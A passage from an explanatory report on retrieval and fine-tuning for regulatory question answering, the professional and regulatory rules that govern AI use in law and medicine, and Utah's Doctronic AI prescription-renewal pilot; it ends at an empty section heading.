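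These counts come from up to 254 assignments per tool. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucinate and each error were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in their underlying models and prompts, not only in retrieval. Retrieval may have prevented some invented sources, and a stronger model may have improved the argument, but the trial can't establish either.

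Evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed, except for o1-preview on a task where students analysed a single complaint they were given. The model already had the source, so it didn't need to search for anything. Products now commonly combine retrieval with reasoning models, so few buyers still have to choose between the two approaches the trial tested.

### How fine-tuning with adapters works

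Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by training it on examples. Adjusting all of them takes more memory than many compliance teams have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. For a table of parameters *W*, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + sBA$$

where *s* is a fixed scale and *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 4,000 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,000, so training changes only 128,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. Developers can also store the original parameters at lower precision, so that the whole job fits on one graphics card.

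An adapter trained only on questions and answers may teach the model to sound like a compliance officer without teaching it to use the rulebook. Retrieval-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) instead trains the model to read search results. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which 70% of training examples mix the relevant passage with three irrelevant ones, and the other 30% contain only irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages come from the system's own search, so they resemble those the model will see in use. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the training answers, with instructions to use only the supplied passages and to say when they didn't settle the question.

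### Tuning the search on Abu Dhabi's financial rules

Deußer and colleagues wanted a system that a bank could run on its own hardware, because banks often can't send confidential questions to an outside provider. They tested it on ObliQA, a set of questions about the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. The published training and test questions share some source documents, so the researchers divided the documents again to keep test passages out of the training data.

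They built the search on LegalBERT, a small model trained on legal text, and trained it further in two stages. First they turned each question into a statement, hid about 80% of its words, and trained the model to restore them from the passage that answers the question. Then they trained it to place each question closer to its own passage than to other passages. Finally, they combined the model's search by meaning with keyword search, giving meaning a weight of 0.8 and keywords 0.2.

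| Search method | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
| LegalBERT, not adapted | 25.6% |
| After training on hidden words | 49.5% |
| After training to separate passages | 73.2% |
| After adding keyword search | 77.4% |
| Keyword search alone | 67.8% |
| E5-large-v2, a general embedding model | 75.8% |

Adaptation tripled the share. But the legal model was by far the worst method before adaptation, so training on legal text doesn't guarantee good legal search. Even after both rounds of training, it was slightly behind the general E5-large-v2. Adding keyword search put it 1.6 points ahead, but the researchers didn't try adding keyword search to E5-large-v2, which might have erased that lead. The legal model is about a third the size of E5-large-v2, though, which matters on limited hardware.

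*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) tested other embedding models on the same rulebooks, with the questions split differently. A finance model beat OpenAI's general one by about five points, but adding keyword search to both cut the lead to 1.5 points. A team with little time should therefore probably add keyword search before it trains any model.

Even the best version from Deußer and colleagues failed to get the right passage to the model in more than a fifth of cases. This figure may slightly understate the failure rate, because they chose some settings using the same questions on which they report results. They also discarded 989 question-passage pairs whose passages fell on both sides of the new division of the data, which leaves fewer of the multi-provision questions that make compliance work hard.

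### Tuning the model that writes the answer

Deußer and colleagues then tested five small models on 150 questions, giving each model the same search results. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with RePASs, an automatic measure that *RIRAG* (2024) introduced with ObliQA. They also tested the Abu Dhabi adapters, without further training, on questions about Australian case law.

| Model | Plain instructions | Three examples in the prompt | With adapter | Australian law, plain instructions | Australian law, with adapter |
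|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 | 0.662 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.477 | 0.453 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.659 | 0.666 | training failed | 0.562 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.735 | 0.702 | training failed | 0.604 | – |

Adapters trained on no more than 200 examples raised the scores of three models, but Gemma-3-12B learned almost nothing from the training, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gave inconsistent answers after the researchers merged in its adapter. A team therefore can't assume that the method will work on its chosen model.

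Two results weaken the case for fine-tuning. Qwen reached the same score with three worked examples in its prompt, which takes an afternoon and no training. The highest score, 0.735, came from an unadapted model. A team could therefore have done as well by trying another model or prompt, although the same three examples made Teuken, Gemma-2 and DeepSeek worse.

Qwen and Gemma-2 performed worse on Australian law with the adapters than without them, and only Teuken kept some of its gain. Gemma-2 had learned to write short, rulebook-style answers, which covered almost none of a long judgment. A bank that works under several regulators will probably need to train a separate adapter for each.

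### Why did answering without the rulebook score almost as well?

Deußer and colleagues also ran a closed-book control, in which two of the models answered without any passages from the rulebook. Qwen's score fell from 0.668 to 0.657 and Teuken's from 0.673 to 0.662, a drop of only 0.011 each. But when the researchers read the closed-book answers, they found plausible regulatory prose that cited nothing, misstated duties and left out binding conditions.

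The reason lies in how RePASs combines its three parts:

$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + O + 1}{3}$$

*E* measures how well the retrieved passages support each sentence of the answer, *C* measures how strongly they contradict it, and *O* is the share of duties in the passages that the answer covers.

| | Support (*E*) | Contradiction (*C*) | Duties covered (*O*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With passages | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
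| Closed-book | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |

Without the passages, Qwen covered far fewer duties, and *O* fell by 0.132. But *C*, which penalises contradictions, also fell by 0.108, and this cancelled most of the loss. Vague answers are hard to contradict. If a rule requires firms to report a breach within 72 hours, the answer "firms must report breaches promptly" is consistent with the rule and supported by it, but useless to someone who needs to know the deadline. An answer that gives the wrong deadline loses points.

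The formula also has no term for citations or for the question. It compares the answer with the passages that the search retrieved, even if they are the wrong ones, so an answer that faithfully summarises an irrelevant rule can score well. Chasandras and colleagues exploited this by pasting together sentences about duties from the retrieved passages instead of writing an answer. The result scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for human experts.

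This also affects the fine-tuning results, which use the same measure. GPT-4o-mini's model answers listed every duty in the passages, which raises the RePASs score. Qwen's coverage rose from 0.301 to 0.409 with the adapter, and coverage is the one part of the score that clearly separated answers with and without the rulebook. The adapters probably made answers more complete, but no experts marked the answers, so it is unknown whether they also became more correct.

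### Does medical or legal fine-tuning beat current general models?

There is little direct evidence on whether fine-tuned models outperform much stronger general ones. Deußer and colleagues compared small models with adapted versions of the same models, as did an earlier study of German statutes that they cite. These comparisons show that an adapter can improve a weak model, but not that the improved model would beat a much stronger general one. There seems to be no published comparison of a medical or legal fine-tune with the general models of late 2026 in which both were given the same documents and instructions.

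The closest evidence comes from commercial products. OpenAI's legal model beats the company's general model on the Legal Agent Benchmark, but the scores don't separate the effect of further training from that of different instructions or tools. OpenEvidence's perfect MedQA score is even less informative, because general models were already scoring close to the maximum.

Fine-tuning can produce a useful model for a narrow task. Li's small model, for example, classifies trial results by sorting supplied evidence into three categories. Advising on an unfamiliar regulation is a very different task.

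### When is each method worth using?

An organisation needs retrieval when the relevant rules may have changed since the model was trained, because the training data won't include later amendments. It also needs retrieval when the answer must cite a provision. A model without retrieval may give the right article number, but nobody can tell from the answer whether the number was memorised or made up. Retrieval is also necessary when the work depends on internal documents, such as contracts, policies or trial data, which were never in the training data. At least one of these conditions holds for most regulatory work.

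If the answer depends on one short document, staff can give the model that document instead of relying on a search system, which could miss it. A model can explain what a "conflict of interest" is without any documents, provided nobody intends to rely on the exact legal wording.

Fine-tuning is worth trying when confidentiality forces an organisation to use small models on its own hardware, since small models can improve the most from it. It may also help when the output must have a fixed form or the model must behave in a particular way, such as declining to answer when the retrieved passages don't settle the question. Clear instructions and a few examples should come first, because they take little effort and sometimes work as well. Fine-tuning is a bad way to store rules, because a fine-tuned model doesn't update when the law changes and a reviewer can't look up a provision in it.

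Retrieval is justified when the work depends on a particular text, and fine-tuning when a particular model falls short in a way that training can correct. A specialised field isn't enough to justify either method. Current general models have learned most of the specialist words that lawyers and doctors use, and LegalBERT's poor search results show how little a model gains from vocabulary alone.

Adding retrieval or fine-tuning changes the system, so earlier test results no longer apply. Das and colleagues found that GPT-5's rate of unsupported GDPR answers rose from 20% to 36% when only the search method changed. A new test should check separately whether the search finds the right passages and whether each citation supports its claim, and it should include questions that the documents can't answer. Running the same test without the documents takes little extra work. If the score barely drops,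 either the model already knew the answers or the scoring is faulty, and reading twenty answers will usually show which.

Neither retrieval nor fine-tuning removes the need for review. Retrieval makes review quicker because an officer can open the cited provision, but she still has to check whether another provision should have been cited.

### A public-law question to a model with web search

Suppose a compliance officer asks a leading general model which AI Act deadlines now apply to her company's recruitment software. Answering requires retrieval, because the law changed in July 2026 and she needs an article to cite. Web search already provides it, and fine-tuning is unnecessary.

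Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of 200 US legal research questions in July 2025, supports this choice. ChatGPT with web search was right 80% of the time, the same as the average of three specialist legal tools, and all four did better than lawyers who worked without generative AI. ChatGPT scored six points lower than the specialist tools for the quality of its cited sources, but it beat them on questions that required the latest information. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, so weaker tools may be missing from the comparison.

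The main risk for the officer is that the search returns a law firm's summary written before the amendment. She should tell the model to use the official consolidated text, then open the cited article herself and check its date. If she needed the same answer for every EU country's national law, she would need more than a single search: a tool that goes through each country's law in turn, as STARA does for US states.

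### A confidential bank query on local hardware

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a planned loan to a director's company needs approval from the bank's regulator, but its policy forbids sending the director's name or the details of the deal outside the bank. The bank should first check whether it can separate the general question from the confidential facts. If asking about the general rule on loans to directors' companies would reveal nothing about the deal, staff can ask a leading model about that rule and apply the answer to the facts themselves.

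If the question can't be divided, the bank needs a local model that retrieves passages from the regulator's rulebook and the bank's own lending policy. It should compare several models on the same passages, then try worked examples in the prompt, and train an adapter only if the answers are still incomplete. Deußer and colleagues put the practical size limit for a local model at about 12 billion parameters, depending on the firm's budget, so a better server that can run a larger model might help the bank more than an adapter.

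Fine-tuning can also expose confidential data. In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, wrote the training answers. This exposed nothing confidential because the rulebook was public, but a bank that used its own past queries would be sending OpenAI the material it wanted to protect. To avoid this, the bank would have to train on questions about public rules or have a local model write the answers.

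The compliance officer should expect the search to miss relevant provisions fairly often, so she should check the rulebook's contents page as well as the cited rules. Before a large loan, she would be wise to research the question herself, then use the model as a second opinion.

### A drug submission that depends on internal data

A company is drafting the summary of side effects for its application to sell a new drug. The figures are in trial reports that nobody outside the company has seen, so a model can't produce them from general medical knowledge. It needs access to the reports, and that access must follow the company's own permissions.

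A search that returns the ten most similar passages can find the paragraph that explains why patients dropped out, but a safety summary must count every serious side effect, and the search may miss some, including deaths. The company should take the counts from its trial database with an ordinary query and give the model the resulting table to describe. For the rest, it makes sense to supply the relevant sections instead of the whole file. In the FDA drug-label test, models scored much higher with only the relevant passages than with the whole label, although marking errors may account for some of the difference.

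Retrieval can also return an outdated version of a report. A search system will barely distinguish a draft from the final report, even when a late correction changed a number. The company should remove superseded reports from the collection before anyone searches it.

Fine-tuning could help if drafts still don't follow the required format despite a template and clear instructions. The obvious training examples are the company's earlier submissions, but these are full of figures about other drugs, which the model may repeat in new drafts. Testers should therefore search the drafts for those products' names and results, and a reviewer still has to compare every number with the table it came from.

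## What do professional rules and regulators require?

Professional rules place duties on the doctor or lawyer who uses a model but set few requirements for the model's accuracy. For example, a doctor or lawyer reviewing a draft would be expected to compare every number with its source. Regulators of medicines and medical devices ask for evidence about the system itself, and usually want more when nobody checks its output. None of the leading rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union accepts a benchmark score as sufficient.

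### Duties that stay with the professional

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which US states adapt into binding ones. On 29 July 2024 it published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* describes it as the current framework for lawyers' ethical duties when they use these tools.

Lawyers must be competent with AI as well as the law. According to Foley & Lardner's *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, they need a "reasonable understanding" of the technology or help from someone who has it, and they must keep up as it changes. For example, a lawyer who learned in 2023 that chatbots invent cases should now also know that they misquote real ones.

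The duty to verify varies with the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants a model to summarise a large set of long contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. The opinion therefore lets a test replace some case-by-case checking, but it has to be the lawyer's own test on the kind of document she is working with. It doesn't say how large the test should be. If she checks 60 summaries and finds no errors, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 5%, so a set of 2,000 could still contain 100 bad summaries. Court filings leave much less room for sampling, because lawyers also owe a duty of candour to the court, and judges have punished many lawyers for citing invented cases.

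The opinion requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Partners must also set clear policies on AI and make sure that their staff follow them, so a partner who gives a junior more drafts than anyone could read is herself answerable under that duty.

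Disclosure is the most flexible of these duties. A lawyer must tell the client she used a model if the client asks, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as whether to settle. She doesn't have to volunteer that she used it for minor tasks such as tidying up a letter.

The ABA expects its opinion on generative AI to need updating as the tools develop, according to 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice*. It also speculates that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently, in which case not using it could breach their duty.

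UK health regulators are taking a similar approach but have settled fewer details. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported on 10 September 2026. The Commission says clinicians are responsible for becoming competent in the technologies their role involves, and must remain able to use their own judgement and challenge a model's output. In return, they should get training, guidance and a way to raise concerns (Fitness to Practise News, *AI healthcare regulation report highlights need for professional standards and clear accountability*, 2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Bone, *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report*, 2026).

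A week after the Commission's report, the Professional Standards Authority, ten professional regulators and an alliance of 28 accredited registers issued a joint statement on AI. It covers doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and many others, but contains no new rules. According to ICT&health's *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI*, the organisations only commit to writing shared principles. A nurse who uses a model today therefore has to work out how her existing duties apply to it.

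Existing professional standards may be enough for most purposes. In April, the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) recommended that guidance start by helping professionals apply the standards they already have. It also pointed out that some health and care staff belong to neither a regulated profession nor an accredited register, and that their employers' rules have to protect the public. Unlicensed staff in regulatory affairs are in the same position.

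### How the FDA ties evidence to use

A model's output may become part of the evidence that a medicine is safe, so drug regulators can't rely on a professional's duties alone. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework for judging such output, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular context of use, not in general. The context of use is the model's exact role in answering a particular question.

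The framework has seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's context of use, and rates the model risk. The company then plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

Model risk combines the model's influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with the other evidence behind a decision, and the consequence of getting that decision wrong. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause life-threatening reactions, and a model's output determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The model risk is high because nothing else informs the decision and an error could kill someone.

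Checking a model's output can lower the risk without changing the model. Suppose a drug company receives 10,000 reports of side effects a year. About 1,000 describe side effects that are both serious and unexpected, which US rules require the company to report within 15 days. The rest can wait for a periodic summary. On a test with 200 urgent reports, a model recognises 196, or 98%. The company could use the model in two ways.

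| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the model | Which reports should the safety officer read first? | Which reports must go to the FDA within 15 days? |
| What people do | The officer reads and classifies every report within a week | Nobody reads the "routine" reports until the periodic summary |
| Influence | Low | High |
| Consequence of a model error | An urgent report waits a few extra days | An urgent report misses the deadline, and a danger to patients may go unnoticed |
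| Model risk | Low | High |
| Urgent reports late because of the model | None | About 20 a year |

The figure of 20 is also uncertain. The Wilson interval for 196 out of 200 runs from 95.0% to 99.2%, so the true number of late reports could be from 8 to 50 a year. The uncertainty hardly matters in the checked version, but in the unchecked version the company would need a much larger test before it could defend the arrangement to an inspector.

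In a third arrangement, the officer sees the model's label on each report and confirms or changes it. The company could easily rate the model's influence too low here, because a person checks every report. If she caught only 35% of the model's errors, the best rate in the experiment with patient messages, 13 of the 20 urgent reports would still be late. The rating should depend on how well she checks, which the company can measure by planting errors among the labels.

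The FDA's framework doesn't cover AI that a company uses for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, as long as that use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that improves the wording of a safety summary, but it may apply if the model is used to select which side effects the summary mentions. The FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

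In October 2026, nearly two years later, the framework was still a nonbinding draft, according to *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The draft has also become harder to find. Under an executive order, federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as FDA (2026) explains on its AI resources page.

### When does advice to a clinician become a medical device?

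Whether clinicians can check the software's advice also affects whether device law applies. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device in the US if it meets certain conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must support a health professional's decision, and it must let her review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption. According to the FDA's guidance, urgent decisions are also a problem because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

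The UK makes a similar distinction for tools that listen to consultations. The MHRA doesn't regulate these tools as medical devices if their only purpose is to transcribe or summarise the conversation, draft letters or suggest codes "for a clinician to review", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

Both lines assume that professionals who can check a tool's output will do so, but the experiments on supervision give little support for this. Even the doctors in the dermatology experiment, who could read the passages behind each answer as the US exemption requires, left most of the model's errors uncorrected. Neither country requires developers to measure how many errors reviewers catch before relying on the exemption, so a tool can avoid device regulation even if nobody has tested that safeguard.

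The exemptions are still reasonable for many tools, since requiring device approval for every program that drafts a letter would be slow and expensive. The weakness would matter less if clinics using these tools tested their own reviewers. The MHRA comes close to recommending this when it advises users to consider what information and practices they need for safe deployment.

### Europe's rules for factories and high-risk systems

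The strictest European proposal concerns good manufacturing practice, the rules that medicine factories must follow. In July 2025, European authorities published a draft of Annex 22, the first part of those rules to deal with AI. In critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only fixed models that give the same output for the same input. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the draft would bar language models from critical uses but allow them in non-critical ones, with a trained person responsible for making sure that the output is suitable. A language model could draft a training manual, for example, but it couldn't decide whether to release a batch of vaccine.

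The ban on language models in critical uses may not last. Drug companies asked regulators in February 2026 to allow them under strong risk controls, according to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). The agency has been reconsidering the ban and held a workshop on the annex in the summer (GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*). The annex still had no final text in mid-October, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

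Lifting the ban might make less difference than the companies hope. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft's other requirements are also hard for a language model to meet. A manufacturer must prove that the test data played no part in training, which is nearly impossible when the developer won't disclose its training data. The draft also calls for well-calibrated confidence scores and explanations of the model's decisions.

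Two other provisions in the draft would be useful outside factories. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often its current staff make mistakes. And if a manufacturer tests a model less because a person will make the final decision, it must keep records of that person's review, which may have to cover every output. The draft treats testing and review as partial substitutes, much as the ABA does for contract summaries.

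Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers many fields and requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 14 requires people to confirm each result before anyone acts on it only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and generally two people must do so. For other systems, oversight should match the risk and the system's autonomy. A bank could let a model refuse loans without anyone reading the individual decisions, provided that trained staff monitored the system and could step in. Other laws, such as the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, might still require a person to review some cases.

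The AI Omnibus moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed high-risk fields, such as credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, a company can use Article 14 as a design guide but can't cite it as a safeguard that the law already enforces.

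### A law that bans unassisted use

In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, and may use a treatment plan that a model drafted if they have reviewed and approved it. They may not let a model make therapeutic decisions by itself or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A company that offers the public an AI therapist risks a fine of up to $10,000 per violation.

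The same rules apply to a better model, because the Act makes no exception for accuracy. Such a rule makes sense in therapy because a conversation with someone who is suicidal can go wrong in ways that are hard to reproduce in a test, and the client is often in no state to judge the advice. Governments have traditionally reserved work for licensed people for the same reasons.

The ban hurts people who can't find or afford a therapist, for whom a mediocre service would be better than none. It also can't stop someone in Illinois from describing their depression to a general chatbot, so it could push people from products built for therapy, which a regulator might have inspected, to products that weren't designed for it. No study seems to have shown yet whether the Act prevents more harm than it causes.

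### Who answers for an error that nobody had time to catch?

Most of these rules hold a professional responsible for what she approves, which is fair only if she had a real chance to find the error. Suppose a clinic gives a doctor an hour to approve 60 draft letters that each take three minutes to check properly. She has a third of the time she needs. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, she will receive about three bad letters, and some will probably go out under her name.

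Arguably, she should be held responsible anyway. She could have refused to sign, and a patient who is harmed needs someone identifiable to complain to. A rule that excused hurried professionals would also give them less reason to object when an employer cuts the time for checking.

Doctors' representatives object to holding a doctor responsible for decisions that other people made. The National Commission warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame when a system fails. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims and so has an interest in the outcome, agrees with the Commission that clinicians shouldn't be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best control the risk, and it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

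The Commission prefers to divide responsibility between developers, healthcare providers and professionals, partly through contracts. When a manufacturer sells to a hospital, the contract should set out the risk controls that each side will maintain. This could work for a large hospital group, but a small clinic has little power to negotiate with a leading AI company and may have to accept the company's terms.

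Compensation is also a separate matter from discipline. If a patient wins a negligence claim against a doctor employed by an English NHS hospital, the hospital's indemnity scheme normally pays. NHS Resolution, which runs the scheme, published guidance on the same day as the Commission's report explaining how the scheme works when AI is involved. But the scheme can't protect the doctor's registration, so making developers pay more of the damages would do little for a doctor whose main fear is losing her licence.

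In the European Union, developers are about to bear more of the cost. A new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will be able to claim against the manufacturer of a defective AI system without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data suffered by individuals, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore not compensate the gas contractor if regulators fined it because a model had left out a duty, or a client whose lawyer lost a case because of bad AI research. Outside the directive, liability depends largely on national law. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion by the Comité de Bioética de España and the Portuguese and Italian ethics councils, sets out each country's liability model separately.

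The developer of a general model can fairly reply that it can't see how each customer uses the model and didn't choose to give the doctor one minute per letter. But it does control what the model gets wrong across all its customers, what it tells buyers about test results, and whether an update changes the model's behaviour without warning. The employer controls the workload and chooses the reviewer. The doctor is then answerable for errors she had the time and knowledge to find, and for reporting the problem when she had neither.

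To apply this division, an investigator would need to know whether the doctor was careless or the job was impossible. Records of how long reviewers spend on each draft and how many planted errors they catch would help to show which. Without such records, an employer will find it easier to blame the person who signed.

### Does any rule accept a benchmark score?

None of these rules specifies a public benchmark score at which a model may work unchecked or a professional may check its work less.

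| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a person check every output? | What evidence counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | No, it depends on the tool and the task | The lawyer's own tests and experience |
| FDA credibility framework | Draft | No, but independent checks can lower the model risk | Tests matched to the context of use and the risk |
| US exemption for decision support | In force | No, but the clinician must be able to review the basis | None before sale, if the software qualifies |
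| EU Annex 22 | Draft | Sometimes, and language models may not make critical decisions | Tests on independent data, against the process being replaced |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 | No, except for remote biometric identification | Proof that people can oversee the system effectively |
| Illinois therapy law | In force | Yes, for treatment plans and recommendations | No evidence permits unassisted use |

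The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a benchmark score. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and providers to state the systems' level of accuracy in the instructions. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it sets no minimum score. A provider could cite a benchmark result to support its accuracy claim, but would still have to show that the test was relevant to the system's purpose.

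Test results could gain more legal weight in the United States. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach to regulating medical devices that use generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Human professionals prove their competence partly by examination, so a standard test for these devices would be a natural next step. The FDA would then have to decide how much supervised practice a model needs after passing.

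## What has happened where models were allowed to act without a professional?

Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has handled prescription renewals in Utah under a plan that removes physicians' checks in stages. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the best-known pilot of unassisted use had not yet tested it. The results up to then give some evidence of how often physicians agree with the software, but almost none of what happens to patients when nobody checks the renewals.

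### The evidence Doctronic offered

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Its proposal to the state is included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The proposal's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. Doctronic's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2%. When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's in 36.1% of cases. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results convinced the founders that the software could renew prescriptions safely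 and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

Together, the two headline figures mean that in at least 18% of cases, the treatment plans aligned even though the diagnoses didn't. This may be harmless, since many minor illnesses are treated with the same rest and painkillers, but it suggests that the measure of alignment would miss many mistakes.

A bigger problem is that the state approved the software for a different task from the one studied, or in the FDA's terms, a different context of use. An urgent-care clinician has to work out what is causing a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a prescription has to check that the medicine still suits a patient who already has a diagnosis. A woman who takes metformin for diabetes may feel well while her kidneys are failing to clear the drug, and only a blood test would reveal it. The urgent-care study didn't test whether the software notices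 that such a result is missing. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) described the evidence from before deployment as limited.

### What may the software do?

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Under the agreement with Doctronic, the state's licensing division takes no action against the company for authorising prescription renewals without a licence. It also won't discipline a clinician for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal if the clinician had no other part in it. Once the early checks end, a prescription could therefore carry the name of someone who never saw the case. Patients keep their right to sue.

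A renewal begins with an identity check by an outside service. The patient then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and the software confirms that the name matches. Next it queries Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If those records show a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician. Otherwise the software asks why the patient takes the medicine and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it back. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

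The software asks a fixed list of questions, so patients are less likely than the Oxford participants to leave out relevant facts, but it still depends on patients knowing the answers.

The software can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances. It works from a list of about 190 drugs, which excludes all injectable drugs. But the list included some drugs that can do serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

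Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and had several drugs removed, but members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly objected to some that remained. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy then proposed removing flecainide, which has since come off the list, and adding safeguards for several other drugs. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, for example, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding and planned surgery, and pass the case to a physician if any answer was yes. The office could have had this advice before launch if it had asked the boards.

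### When do the physicians stop checking?

The agreement sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Assisted |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Unassisted |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Unassisted |

It also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score for any of them. In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, again without giving a figure. Officials could therefore let the pilot proceed at 91% agreement or hold it back at 98%, and outsiders would have no stated threshold against which to check either decision.

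Utah corrected this in its next such agreement, with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software's decisions to match physicians' on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians review before dispatch, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

The first of these marks works fairly well as a filter. To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If requests are independent, software with a true agreement rate of 99% would pass about 89% of the time, while software with a rate of 97% would pass only about 13% of the time. But the mark counts all disagreements equally, so one dangerous renewal wouldn't stop the pilot if the other 249 were fine. A separate rule for serious errors would help, although by the 3/n rule, even if 250 cases had no serious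 errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

Later accounts of Doctronic's phases differ from the agreement. According to Nonalgorithmic, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, not just the first 250 patients. That would be an improvement, because good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence of good results with antidepressants. It would also help explain why Phase One has lasted so long. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires it to check all of them.

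Reviewing a random 10% of renewals instead of all of them delays the discovery of errors. On average, ten patients will have received a given kind of bad renewal by the time one turns up in the sample. At 5%, it is 20 patients. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error. Sampling therefore works reasonably well for monitoring mild, common problems, but it protects patients poorly against errors that could kill them.

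### What did the first reviews find?

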